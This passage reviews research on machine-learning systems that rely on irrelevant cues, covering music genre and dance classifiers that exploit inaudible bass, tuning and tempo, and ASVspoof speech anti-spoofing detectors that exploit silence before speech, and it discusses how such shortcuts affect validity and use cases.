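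As a control, Rodríguez-Algarra also filtered the training recordings in the thesis. A first-layer SVM trained and tested on filtered recordings scored 73.6% on the random split and 52.6% on the curated split, close to the original 79.2% and 55.0%. The same retrained system scored 30.4% on the random split when tested on unfiltered recordings, so adding the inaudible sound back lowered the score as much as removing it had.

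The thesis suggests that the retrained system may still use the sound below 20 Hz. The filter weakens the same bands by the same amount in every recording, so a fainter version of any pattern survives, and the retrained system can learn it. The results therefore do not establish that this sound was worth less than six points and that the mismatch caused the rest of the fall.

The design of the features makes this plausible. The software takes the logarithm of each band's strength, S. A fixed filter multiplies S by a constant, g, and log(g × S) = log g + log S, so the filter adds the same amount to a given dimension in every recording. The SVM's decisions depend on the distances between vectors, which stay the same if every vector shifts by the same amount. Retraining on filtered audio should therefore produce almost the same system, whether or not that system relies on sound below 20 Hz.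 Filtering only the test recordings shifts their vectors in 12 dimensions, which changes their distances from all the training examples.

Neither experiment can therefore show how much of the 79.2% came from inaudible sound. A better test would be to delete the 12 dimensions and retrain the SVM, much like the 2016 paper's suggestion to redesign the filters to leave out those bands. Another would be to vary the filter at random between recordings, so that the level below 20 Hz no longer predicted the label. Even then, a small drop in accuracy would only show that other cues can replace the inaudible one, and the original system might still have relied on it.

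The evidence supports two narrower conclusions. First, the trained SVMs depend on very low sound, because many of their predictions change when it is removed. Second, the tree's score of 60.4% shows that sound below 20 Hz predicts GTZAN's labels on a random split. The tree's result has no mismatch problem, because it was trained and tested on unfiltered recordings.

### A general method

The 2016 experiments had another weakness. The random and curated splits contained different recordings, so no single trained system faced both tests. Some of the difference could have come from easier test excerpts or better training examples. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, proposed a procedure that avoids this:

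1. The investigator lists possible confounders and chooses an intervention for each. It can be a change in which recordings go into the test set or a change to the audio itself.
2. The investigator draws many training sets from the collection and builds an ordinary test set for each from the recordings left over.
3. The investigator makes altered copies of each test set, one for every combination of interventions.
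4. The investigator trains many kinds of system and scores each one on all versions of its test set.

For artists, the altered copy omits every test recording whose artist also appears in the training set. In GTZAN this could easily leave a genre with no test recordings, since only nine artists supply all the Blues. The procedure therefore keeps some artists out of training when necessary, to guarantee a minimum number of test recordings per genre. The team called this sampling method the "regulated bootstrap".

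The team trained 3,840 systems, one for each combination of 40 training sets drawn from GTZAN, 12 sets of features and eight learning algorithms. Removing shared artists lowered the average score by 8.5 points, and by 19 points for Blues. To check whether the smaller test sets caused the drop, the team also removed recordings at random. Scores stayed the same or rose in about 54% of comparisons after random removal, but in only 13% after removing shared artists.

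The researchers used a filter that let through sound from 20 Hz upwards and cut everything below 19 Hz by 60 decibels. Systems with scattering features lost between 41% and 57% of their score on average, depending on the features. Systems with any other set of features lost at most 4% on average. The filter was steep enough to largely rule out a loss of audible bass as the explanation. The systems with other features also serve as a control. Many of those features discard sound below 20 Hz anyway, and the systems that used them worked almost as well on filtered recordings, so the filter had not damaged the music.

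Filtering lowered the share of Hip hop excerpts recognised by only 5.5%, compared with 37.2% for Jazz. The team cited these figures in reply to the objection that very deep bass is a proper sign of some genres, such as hip hop. The result is suggestive, but a confused system that often answers "Hip hop" would also still recognise most of the Hip hop excerpts.

The two confounders, artist repetition and low-frequency sound, overlapped again for scattering features, but they affected the ranking of systems differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.91 between the ordinary test and the test without shared artists, and 0.52 between the ordinary test and the high-pass test, which filtered out low frequencies. Artist repetition mostly inflated all the scores together, whereas low-frequency sound often affected which system appeared better.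 With two-layer scattering features, for example, a simple algorithm called naive Bayes moved from last place to first after filtering, excluding a badly configured neural network.

The team trained all these systems on unfiltered audio, so the mismatch objection still applies to the size of the losses. They argue for altering only the training audio or only the test audio, because a fixed change to both may leave the link between cue and label intact. They also used default settings, and well-tuned systems might behave differently. The procedure cannot find a confounder that nobody has thought of.

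Researchers continued to use random splits of GTZAN. *The Scattering Transform Network with Generalized Morse Wavelets* (Chak, Saito and Weber, 2022) used one to compare two kinds of scattering filter, and reported 77.9% for the new kind against 73.7% for the usual kind. The new filters may well be better, but a four-point gain is small compared with the effect of sharing artists between training and test sets, and the comparison doesn't show whether the gain would hold on a curated split.

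### Tuning

Sound below 20 Hz affects only systems whose features retain it. Qin and Lerch studied an audible cue, tuning. They took a deep network trained to tag music and adapted it to recognise genres. It scored 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-small, a collection of 8,000 clips in eight genres. They then shifted the pitch of the test recordings up or down by as much as five semitones, in steps of about a fifth of a semitone.

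Accuracy generally fell as the pitch shifts grew, which the researchers had expected because large shifts distort the sound, but it peaked at or near each whole semitone and dipped in between. Most modern music uses a standard tuning in which the A above middle C is 440 Hz. A shift of one semitone moves each note onto another standard pitch, whereas a shift of half a semitone puts it between two. The network was therefore sensitive to whether the music was in standard tuning.

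This pattern is evidence against the suspicion that pitch-shifting software caused the errors. Damage from processing should increase with the size of the shift, so it can't easily explain why shifting by a whole semitone did less harm than shifting by half of one. Qin and Lerch also reviewed the software's code and talked to its developers to make sure it did not favour particular shifts.

The pattern was strong for Pop and slight for Rock, and Jazz was robust to shifts in general. Qin and Lerch suggest that electronic instruments usually default to 440 Hz, while players of acoustic instruments choose their own tuning, so the network was trained on more varied tunings in acoustic genres. If so, the dips may show only that it was trained on little pop in other tunings. They don't establish that tuning helped it reach 88.0%.

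When Qin and Lerch added pitch-shifted copies to the training data, including some shifted by less than a semitone, the peaks and dips disappeared. Shifting training recordings only by whole semitones, as is common, might not remove them, because the copies keep the original relation to standard tuning. A fixed high-pass filter can also leave the differences between recordings intact, because it changes every recording in the same way.

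## A dance-style recogniser that measures tempo, and what makes a cue irrelevant

In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm investigated a highly accurate recogniser of dance music and suspected that it relied mainly on tempo, the speed of the beat. Unlike sound below 20 Hz, tempo can't be dismissed as a fault in the recordings. The system was supposed to recognise rhythm, so whether it was a horse depends on whether tempo is irrelevant to that task. Sturm therefore had to define "irrelevant".

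### The system and its features

In 2013 a deep network designed by Aggelos Pikrakis won the Latin genre task at MIREX, an annual evaluation of music-analysis software, with 77.6% accuracy. The task's dataset, the Latin Music Database, was private, so Sturm trained the same algorithms on a public one, BALLROOM. It has 698 half-minute excerpts, which researchers downloaded around 2004 from a website about ballroom dancing. Sturm merged the two kinds of waltz, leaving seven labels. After training on 492 excerpts, the network correctly labelled 190 of the other 206, or 92%.

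Simon Dixon and colleagues, who introduced BALLROOM, wanted programs to learn "repetitive rhythmic patterns" from it. A rhythmic pattern is an arrangement of longer and shorter, stressed and unstressed notes within a bar or two. Playing a cha cha slightly faster changes its tempo but not its rhythmic pattern.

The network's features measure how soon a sound repeats. The software cuts a recording into ten-second segments. Every 5 milliseconds it computes 13 numbers describing the rough shape of the spectrum between 110 Hz and 4.4 kHz. It then compares this sequence with a copy of itself delayed by a lag, l:

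d(l) = (distance between the sequence and its delayed copy) / (number of frames compared)

In music with a steady beat, d dips when the lag equals one beat, and again when it equals one bar. For one BALLROOM waltz at about 180 beats per minute (BPM), the features show repetition at about 0.33 seconds (one beat) and 1 second (one bar of three beats). The software computes d for 800 lags up to four seconds, turns the dips into peaks, and passes these 800 numbers to the network. The network labels each segment, and the recording gets the most common label.

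Because d measures only how much the two copies differ, it discards most information about which pitches or instruments are repeating, so the network couldn't be using melody, harmony or instrumentation. The four-second limit also rules out some rhythms. Sturm calculated that a one-bar, four-beat pattern can fit twice into four seconds only above 120 BPM, and competition rumbas are slower. The cue had to involve timing, but it could still be rhythm, tempo or both.

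### Tempo and label in BALLROOM

The website sold CDs for dance competitions, and the World DanceSport Federation sets a narrow range of tempos for each competition dance. Sturm built a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only tempo. It reproduced many of the labels but confused dances with similar tempos. Sturm then doubled or halved the tempos of some dances, as if a listener were tapping a foot at twice or half the speed. With these adjusted tempos, the classifier did about as well as the deep network. Applying the same factors to the official ranges makes it clear why:

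| Dance | Official tempo (BPM) | Factor | Adjusted tempo (BPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | 100–104 | ½ | 50–52 |
| Jive | 168–176 | ½ | 84–88 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | ½ | 100–104 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 1 | 124–132 |
| Waltz | 84–90 | 2 | 168–180 |
| Viennese waltz | 174–180 | 1 | 174–180 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 2 | 200–216 |
| Cha cha | 120–128 | 2 | 240–256 |

After the adjustment only the two waltzes overlap, and they share a label. However, choosing between half, normal and double speed requires knowing the dance, so a real tempo meter couldn't reach the adjusted score. The result shows only that a system with some other way of making that choice could get the rest of the answer from tempo.

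BALLROOM contains other shortcuts. The bandoneon, a kind of concertina, occurs only in the tango excerpts, so a system that recognised instruments could do well without any information about rhythm. Sturm also reduced each feature curve to its mean, its variance and the number of times it crossed 0.5. A classifier using these three numbers was more than 70% accurate, although they have no clear connection to music.

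### Changing the speed

In a version of the inflation and deflation test, Sturm first stretched or compressed the test recordings in steps of 1%, without changing their pitch, until the network's answer changed. Changes of at most about 6% were enough to correct all 16 errors, or to lower the score to the chance level of 14.3%. A 5% stretch adds only 1.5 seconds to a half-minute excerpt. Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis (2014), in *A closer look at deep learning neural networks*, had already used time stretching to link a similar system's score to tempo.

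Shifting the pitch by up to 16% without changing the speed had little effect. Sturm used the same software to change pitch and tempo, so processing damage is unlikely to explain the effect of the tempo changes. Tempo changes that corrected a label generally moved the recording towards the median tempo of its dance, and those that made a label wrong moved it away. An average increase of only 3.7 BPM changed the labels of twelve cha cha excerpts, mostly to "Tango".

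The fall to chance is a worst case, like other deflated scores. Another experiment gives a better idea of how often such failures happen. Sturm applied 32 different stretches, from 15% shorter to 15% longer, to every test recording and counted all the answers. The network recognised 66% of the waltz copies and about 47% of the cha cha copies, but mislabelled most copies of every other dance. Errors were common even when the stretches weren't chosen to cause them, although the network did better than guessing on waltz and cha cha.

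Sturm also searched for tempos that produced a particular answer. At 95 to 96.5 BPM, the network labelled every cha cha, rumba and tango in the test set "Rumba". At 129 to 130.5 BPM, it labelled every cha cha, jive and tango "Tango". By changing only the tempo, Sturm could make the network give all the cha cha excerpts the same wrong label, and could do this with four different labels. But the network didn't give all 206 recordings the same label at any single tempo, so its answers also depended on something other than tempo.

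### Clicks and random drum patterns

Two experiments tested for that other influence using artificial sounds. Sturm made 200 recordings of a short burst of noise repeating at a steady rate, from 50 to 260 times a minute. They had a beat but nothing to distinguish one dance from another. The network still labelled many of them with high confidence, and the recordings given a dance's label often repeated at that dance's tempo in the training data. For cha cha and rumba the rates matched double the tempo, and for samba half the tempo, as in the table.

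Sturm then stressed every second, third or fourth burst to create a simple metre, and most of the network's labels stayed the same. All the waltzes in BALLROOM have three beats to the bar, but stressing every third burst did not make the network strongly favour "Waltz". This is good evidence that metre had little influence on its labels, at least in sounds this simple.

In the last experiment, a program generated 6,020 random drum patterns with instruments typical of jive, four beats to the bar and a tempo of 168 to 176 BPM. The network labelled 447 of them with maximum confidence, including 128 as "Jive", 122 as "Waltz" and 79 as "Tango". Sturm found it difficult to hear any resemblance to those dances, but did not run a formal listening test. The result is also evidence against the idea that the network measured only tempo, because all the patterns had a jive tempo and most of the confident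 labels were for other dances. Perhaps the network responded to how often drums actually sounded, which varied between random patterns at the same tempo. This is consistent with Sturm's conclusion, which attributes the score to "some cue highly related to" the link between tempo and label, rather than to tempo itself.

A follow-up study, *¿El Caballo Viejo?* (Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen, 2015), supports that caution. It rebuilt the winning MIREX system with the Latin Music Database, where tempo and label seem less closely linked. Tempo changes of at most 6% still greatly lowered or raised the system's score. Its features measure repetition in seconds, so changing the tempo moves every peak, whether or not tempo predicts the label. Sensitivity to tempo is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a system uses tempo as a shortcut to the label. The evidence is stronger for BALLROOM, because tempo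 also predicts the labels there and the network's answers to plain clicks often followed the tempos of the dances.

### Is tempo irrelevant?

An obvious objection is that tempo helps define a dance. The federation's rules specify it, and Dixon and colleagues called it one of the most important features for determining dance genre. A waltz and a Viennese waltz differ partly in speed.

Sturm gives four replies:

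1. Researchers usually treat rhythm and tempo as separate properties, and Dixon and colleagues designed rhythm features that do not change with tempo.
2. The federation's rules decide which music is eligible for competitions, not which style it belongs to, and several BALLROOM recordings break them.
3. The original task was to learn rhythmic patterns, so accepting tempo instead changes the goal after seeing the result.
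4. Somebody who needs to find rhythmic patterns would get little help from this system.

The second reply is only partly convincing, because BALLROOM's labels come from a website for dance competitors, to whom tempo matters. The third is a fair criticism of the researchers' claims, but it would not matter to a user who never cared about rhythm. The fourth is the strongest, because it makes relevance depend on what somebody wants the system for.

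In *Formalizing the Problem of Music Description* (2014), Sturm, Bardeli and colleagues developed this idea into a definition. A problem is well defined only when it has a use case, which specifies the music, the form of the recordings, the descriptions the system may give, and the criteria for success. Those criteria can restrict how the system reaches its answer as well as which answer it gives. For example, a use case can require a tempo estimate to come from the frequency of onsets, the moments when notes begin.

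The same cue can then be relevant in one use case and irrelevant in another. Sturm's example of a clear use case is Shazam, the app that identifies a song from a few seconds of sound. It has to find one exact recording, so the peculiarities of a particular studio or performance, which can be confounders for a genre recogniser, are useful to it. For tempo, two invented use cases show the difference:

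| | Dance studio | Music archive |
|---|---|---|
| Music | Waltzes, tangos and quicksteps for competitions | Popular music of all kinds |
| Recordings | Tracks from competition CDs | Tracks at any tempo |
| Descriptions | "Waltz", "Tango" or "Quickstep" | "Cha cha rhythm" or no label |
| Success | At least 95% of tracks go into the right playlist | The program finds the rhythm at any tempo and rejects tracks without it |

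In the studio, tempo is enough to tell the dances apart. Their official ranges are 84–90, 124–132 and 200–208 BPM, which remain separate even if the program sometimes reports half or double the true tempo. In the archive, the same approach misses some cha chas and mistakes other music for them. A slow cha cha at 104 BPM has the tempo of a rumba, and a rock song at 124 BPM has the tempo of a cha cha, whatever rhythm the drummer plays.

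The use case also determines which changes to a recording count as irrelevant transformations. Speeding up a track by 5% should not change the answer for the archive, but it often should for an organiser who checks music against competition rules, since the permitted tempo range for cha cha extends only about 3% either side of its midpoint.

Other researchers define irrelevance differently. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides a system's input into core and spurious features. A spurious feature adds information about the label, y, during training but not in deployment:

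- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

If rhythm is the core feature, tempo is spurious in an archive where it doesn't help predict the dance style once the rhythm is known. On the studio's CDs it does help, so it isn't spurious there. This definition is easier to test than Sturm's because it depends only on probabilities, but it doesn't specify how the system should reach its answer.

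There is no agreed definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also notes. In a sample of machine-learning publications, *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) found four reasons for objecting to a correlation. The most common was that it would not generalise to new data (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). Some publications gave more than one reason. These criteria can conflict. People can hear tempo and use it to recognise dances, so tempo, unlike inaudible bass, meets the last criterion, but in the archive it still fails on generalisation and relevance.

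### Four kinds of validity

A use case specifies what a system should do, but a researcher still has to show that an experiment supports a claim about the system. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of validity, following Shadish, Cook and Campbell's standard textbook on experimental design. Validity here means the truth of a conclusion drawn from evidence, so the same experiment can support one conclusion but not another.

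A simpler experiment on BALLROOM illustrates the four kinds. It keeps all eight original labels, describes each recording by 13 numbers about its timing, and compares two families of classifier, Gaussian and nearest-neighbour. All the classifiers were between 66% and 72% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing.

**Statistical conclusion validity** concerns whether two things really vary together. The gap between these scores and guessing is far too large to be luck. The evidence that Gaussian classifiers are better than nearest-neighbour ones for this task is weaker. The best Gaussian classifier had an F-score of 0.717 and the best nearest-neighbour one 0.689, but when Sturm and Flexer repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits, the best Gaussian classifier scored higher in only about three out of five.

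**Internal validity** concerns whether a supposed cause really produced the result, such as whether the classifiers scored well because they had learned to recognise rhythm. Sturm and Flexer changed the speed of the test recordings without changing their pitch, and changes within 15% were enough to bring every classifier down to a level not significantly different from random selection. Here they applied the same change to all the recordings rather than searching for the worst one for each, so the fall can't be explained by picking the most damaging changes. The classifiers must have depended heavily on tempo, although they may have used rhythm as well.

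**Construct validity** concerns whether a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Accuracy on BALLROOM is supposed to measure rhythm recognition, but the dataset's labels can stand for a rhythm, a dance or a required tempo. Solving this problem requires changing the experiment, for instance by varying the tempo so that it no longer predicts the label. A different classifier or statistical test would not solve it.

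**External validity** concerns whether a finding holds elsewhere. Over a decade later, other researchers had collected 3,484 more recordings from the same website. When Sturm and Flexer tested the original classifiers on this Extended BALLROOM dataset, accuracy was between 62% and 68%, only slightly lower than before. The classifiers could therefore also predict these labels for new recordings. But tempo and dance were probably still linked in those recordings, so the classifiers may still not have recognised rhythm.

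Sturm and Flexer acknowledge that the experiment uses old methods and a small dataset. They reply that more data or a different learning method does not remove the problem, and that they could use BALLROOM as an example because researchers had already studied its contents closely. The labels in a larger collection from the same website would be just as ambiguous.

### When a horse is good enough

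The result on Extended BALLROOM can also support the opposite view. A dance studio that buys its music from that website could still use the system on recordings made available a decade later. The studio may have no reason to care whether the system uses rhythm or tempo. Users often want correct answers rather than a particular method, and a system that predicts well in its intended setting provides them.

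One of Sturm's own examples strengthens this argument. Sturm imagines a system that recognises the rhythm of a waltz perfectly but guesses at every other dance. It would score about 28.5% on BALLROOM, and researchers would probably discard it in favour of the tempo-based network. Sturm warns that judging systems by accuracy can lead researchers to reject real progress in this way. But for sorting competition CDs, the network would be the right choice.

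This agrees with Sturm's view that a horse can suffice for some applications. Sturm and colleagues describe a case where it hardly matters which cues the system uses. In 1997 Roger Dannenberg and colleagues built a program that let a musician communicate with an accompanying computer by playing in different styles, such as "lyrical" or "frantic". The program only had to respond quickly and reliably to one performer, who could try it out and decide whether it worked. Even so, it was less accurate when they tested it in a live performance than it had been in the laboratory.

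A good score on a random split is therefore not enough to justify using a horse. The cue must also predict the label in the setting where people will use the system. For the dance studio, this means its CDs must keep to the official tempos. If the studio starts buying pop songs for its tango classes, the system may fail without warning. The studio can catch such failures by occasionally checking new tracks by ear, even if nobody knows what the cue is. Knowing the cue makes it much easier to predict which changes will make the system fail.

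The user must also need only the answer. A playlist is no worse for being made using tempo, but a historian would be wrong to use the same labels as evidence that cha cha rhythms spread through popular music. Sellers can encourage such mistakes by advertising a tempo-based system as a rhythm recogniser. If they describe it accurately, buyers can also ask whether an ordinary tempo meter would do the job more cheaply.

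The errors must also be acceptable, and an average may not show where they occur. A system that relies on tempo will tend to fail on recordings with unusual tempos. This might hardly affect the studio, but it would be a serious fault in a program meant to find unusual performances.

Finally, nobody should have both a reason and the means to manipulate the cue, because a system that is good enough for cooperative users can be useless once somebody profits from its mistakes. Dancers gain little by fooling a playlist program, but people have a stronger incentive in other applications. Sturm and Flexer describe an attack in which researchers altered audio to inflate play counts in a music recommender.

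## Spoofing detectors that measure the silence before speech

Automatic speaker verification systems use a person's voice to check whether they are who they claim to be. An attacker can replay a recording of the real person, generate speech in that person's voice from text (text-to-speech), or alter a recording of someone else to sound like that person (voice conversion). A spoofing detector, also called a countermeasure, decides whether speech is genuine human speech (bona fide) or spoofed. Attackers have good reason to look for the cues a detector relies on. Many detectors turned out to rely on the silence before and after the speech, which is very easy to manipulate.

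### The ASVspoof challenges

Most of the evidence comes from ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015. The organisers release labelled recordings for training and development, and teams then score an evaluation set.

| Data | Spoofed speech | Evaluation recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Replayed | Many loudspeakers, microphones and rooms |
| 2019 logical access | Text-to-speech and voice conversion | Clean audio |
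| 2019 physical access | Replayed | Simulated rooms |
| 2021 logical access | The same attacks as in the 2019 evaluation set | Mostly sent over telephone networks |
| 2021 deepfake | More than 100 attack algorithms | Mostly compressed as for social media |
| 2021 physical access | Replayed | Nine real rooms |

The 2017 data contains short fixed phrases, such as "OK Google", from 42 speakers. According to the survey *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), it covers 61 combinations of recording device, replay device and environment. The 2019 logical access data uses 17 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Six of them produced the spoofed speech for training and development. The evaluation set uses the other 11 and two of those six, so a detector has to recognise attacks it was not trained on. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best team achieved an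 EER of 0.22% on this set.

The lowest EER for logical access in the 2021 competition was 1.32%. The organisers released no new training data that year, so teams had to train on the 2019 recordings (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *ASVspoof 2021*). Any quirk of the 2019 training data could therefore affect both competitions.

### Clicks and gaps in the 2017 data

*A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems* gave the first warning. It found that some bona fide recordings in the replay data began with a run of exact zeros, while replayed ones did not. Chettri and Sturm could use this cue to fool detectors. The organisers then released a corrected version 2.0 of the data.

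Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, examined the corrected version. By then more than 60 papers had used the dataset. The team listened to every training and development recording, and to the bona fide evaluation recordings, and inspected their waveforms. About 60% of the bona fide training files had noise, music or silence in the first 300 milliseconds, whereas 69% of the spoofed ones had speech within that time. Other differences were more peculiar:

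| Sound at the start of a training file | Bona fide | Spoofed |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt click | 36.4% | 2.5% |
| Telephone keypad tone | 0% | 45.6% |
| More than 10 ms of exact zeros | 19.1% | 0% |

To make the replays, the experimenters joined many utterances, with a keypad tone between consecutive utterances, replayed the whole sequence, and used the tones to cut the new recording into separate files. Part of a tone often remained in these files.

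To find out which of these sounds mattered, Chettri and colleagues edited test files and ran them through five trained detectors without changing the decision thresholds. Removing the first 250 milliseconds of the spoofed development files that contained a tone changed at most 2.2% of the answers. Although the tones predicted the label very well in training, the detectors hardly relied on them. Chettri and colleagues suggest that replaying a recording leaves other traces, so a detector could still identify these files as spoofed.

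The clicks had a larger effect. The team took bona fide evaluation files that began with a click and that a detector had accepted, and cut the first 100 milliseconds. The detectors then rejected between 6.5% and 23% of these files. When the team removed everything before and after the speech, the most accurate detector, a convolutional network, rejected about 51% of all bona fide evaluation files, up from 11%.

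That jump overstates the loss. Trimming made both genuine and spoofed recordings look more like spoofs to the detectors, which also accepted fewer spoofed files on the development set. A different threshold would have corrected some of the errors. When the team retrained the network on trimmed speech, its EER on trimmed evaluation files was 14.6%, compared with 10.7% for the original network on untrimmed files. A detector could therefore do fairly well on this dataset without the sounds around the speech.

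When the team trimmed the evaluation files and put the same copied click in front of each one, the original network's EER rose to 36.2%, while the retrained network's rose only to 18.0%. Chettri and colleagues compared detectors that exploit such artefacts to a "horse", and recommended that anyone using the dataset trim the files. The dataset remains in use, for example as the main replay benchmark in *Robust Spoofed Speech Detection via Temporal Pyramid Modeling* (2026).

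### A detector given one number

The cue was simpler in the 2019 logical access data. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that bona fide files usually had much longer silences at the start and end than spoofed files. People usually pause before and after speaking into a microphone. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so their systems produce speech that begins and ends abruptly.

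Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network whose only input was the length of the leading silence in seconds. Its EER on the evaluation set was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the 48 teams in the 2019 competition submitted systems with a higher EER. On preliminary parts of the 2021 data, the network's EER was 19.9% for logical access and 17.4% for deepfakes.

It did much worse on the 2019 development set, with an EER of 31.1%. More of the evaluation attacks had clearly shorter silences, so silence was a more useful cue in the supposedly harder test. A team whose detector did well on these new attacks could easily have concluded that the detector had learned something general about synthetic speech.

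The experiment shows that the duration of silence predicts the labels, but the competition's detectors may have relied on the rest of the recording instead.

### What the trimming experiments compare

Müller and colleagues tested more capable detectors by removing the leading and trailing silence with a trimming tool set to a 40-decibel threshold. The table gives EERs on the 2019 evaluation set.

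| Detector | Trimmed audio | EER with silence | EER after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Training and test | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional-recurrent network | Training and test | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | Training and test | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| LSTM, separate runs | Test only | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| RawNet2 | Training, possibly also test | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Trimming only the test audio leaves the detector unchanged, so the LSTM's EER of 35.3% shows that its outputs depended heavily on the silence. But some of the errors could come from the mismatch between training and test, because the LSTM had never been trained on recordings that began abruptly with speech.

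Trimming both sets removes that mismatch and shows what a new detector can learn without the silence. The retrained LSTM still had an EER of 27.3%, so the mismatch can explain only a small part of the rise. In contrast, the music systems that Rodríguez-Algarra retrained on filtered recordings recovered most of their accuracy. That filter had left a faint copy of the cue in every recording, whereas trimming removes most of the difference in silence duration.

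The convolutional-recurrent network retrained on trimmed audio had an EER of only 0.7% on the development set, which contains the same six attacks as the training set. It had found cues other than leading and trailing silence that worked very well on those attacks but not on new ones. Its high evaluation EER may therefore be due as much to the small variety of attacks in the training data as to the difficulty of detecting synthetic speech without silence.

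RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 competition, takes the raw waveform as input. After trimming, its EER on the preliminary 2021 data rose from 10.4% to 27.4% for logical access and from 6.3% to 20.8% for deepfakes. This extends the finding to a published system, but it is unclear from the paper whether the evaluation audio was trimmed too, so the result separates dependence on silence from mismatch less cleanly. The outcome also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

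Müller and colleagues also tried random 2.4-second excerpts, which only sometimes include the start of a recording. Without any trimming, the three other detectors had evaluation EERs of 19% to 25% on these excerpts. The excerpts were generally long enough for the detectors to work with, because EERs on the known attacks stayed below 5%.

Müller and colleagues concluded that earlier detectors may have learned to rely, at least in part, on the duration of silence. They object to the unequal durations but accept that the content of the silence can be legitimate evidence, since a synthesiser is unlikely to imitate room noise and microphone hiss perfectly. Trimming the silence removes its content as well, so their trimming experiments cannot show whether the detectors used duration or content.

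### Separating duration from content

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, addressed this question with the same 2019 data. They first computed the proportion of silence in each recording:

P = (number of silent frames) / (total number of frames)

P is the proportion of 10-millisecond frames that a voice activity detector marks as silent, including pauses between words as well as silence at the ends. It averages about 0.4 for bona fide speech and is usually much lower for text-to-speech. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses, so its P is about the same as for bona fide speech.

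The team then trained and tested three detectors on several versions of the recordings. In one version they set the silent frames to zero, which removes the content of the silence but keeps its duration and position. In another they masked the speech and left only the silence. In a third they cut out the silence altogether. These are the EERs on the evaluation set:

| Recording | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
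|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Silence set to zero | 3.4% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Speech masked | 6.2% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Silence cut out | 20.1% | 26.4% | 21.0% |

Setting the silence to zero raised SENet's EER by 2.3 points, whereas cutting it out raised the EER by 19 points. Zeroing keeps the timing of the silence but removes its content, so the timing must account for most of the difference. LCNN even improved without the content. The comparison is slightly unfair, since zeros mark the pauses more clearly than background noise does, and cutting out pauses joins pieces of speech that were originally separate.

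The EER also depended heavily on how much silence the team removed. With 30-millisecond frames, which leave more silence behind, SENet's EER was only 8.7%, and AASIST's was 17.5%. An EER for speech "without silence" therefore depends partly on how the software defines silence.

### Text-to-speech and voice conversion

The results differ sharply between the two kinds of attack, which the overall figures don't show. In the next table, A10 is a text-to-speech system, and A17, A18 and A19 are voice conversion systems. The detector is SENet in every row except the first, which uses P alone as the score.

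| Information available | A10 | A17 | A18 | A19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0.4% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| Unprocessed recording | 0.4% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Silence set to zero | 0.8% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Speech masked | 0.7% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| Silence cut out | 35.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 4.5% |

The proportion of silence alone separated A10's spoofed speech from bona fide speech almost perfectly. It also largely separated the two for all ten text-to-speech attacks in the evaluation set, giving EERs between 0.2% and 7.9%. With the silence removed, SENet could barely detect A10, and AASIST's EER for it was 45.6%, close to guessing.

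P is almost useless for detecting voice conversion. But SENet could detect A18 fairly well from the silence alone, so it must have used something other than the amount of silence, most likely its content. For example, in the silences produced by one type of conversion software, Zhang and colleagues found white noise and breathing but none of the small sounds that go with speaking, such as the lips touching. Removing the silence did little to reduce SENet's performance here, because the converted speech itself contained enough information for detection.

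The result for A19 is harder to explain. Its software converts only the frames it classifies as speech and copies the rest, so its silences should be almost identical to real ones. SENet still had an EER of 12.8% when given only the silence. Zhang and colleagues point to faint vertical bands in the spectrogram that look like brief impulses of noise. Perhaps the team's voice activity detector marked the start of speech later than the conversion software did, so some converted sound counted as silence.

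### Is either cue legitimate?

The amount of silence varies between text-to-speech systems. Zhang and colleagues found low proportions of silence in three systems from the 2015 competition and in one of the two in another dataset, FAD. FAD's other system, based on the widely used Tacotron 2, produced about as much silence as real speakers. The cue therefore depends on how a developer prepared the data rather than on synthesis alone, although it might still help to screen unedited output from a known synthesiser.

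The silence before speech is a poor basis for security, because an attacker can add silence to a spoofed file. Zhang and colleagues attached silence from genuine recordings to both ends of every spoofed file. SENet's equal error rate rose from 1.1% to 23.1% on the 2019 evaluation set, and from 23.0% to 72.7% on the 2021 deepfake data. The second result is worse than guessing, which means that SENet tended to score spoofed files as more genuine than the genuine ones.

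The team also attached white noise instead of real pauses, which restored the missing duration but with the wrong content. SENet's EER rose to only 2.9%, while AASIST's rose to 12.6%, compared with 15.9% when real pauses were used. Evidently, AASIST could be misled by almost any quiet sound of suitable length, while SENet's decisions depended on what the silence sounded like. The overall finding that timing matters most therefore does not hold equally for every detector or attack.

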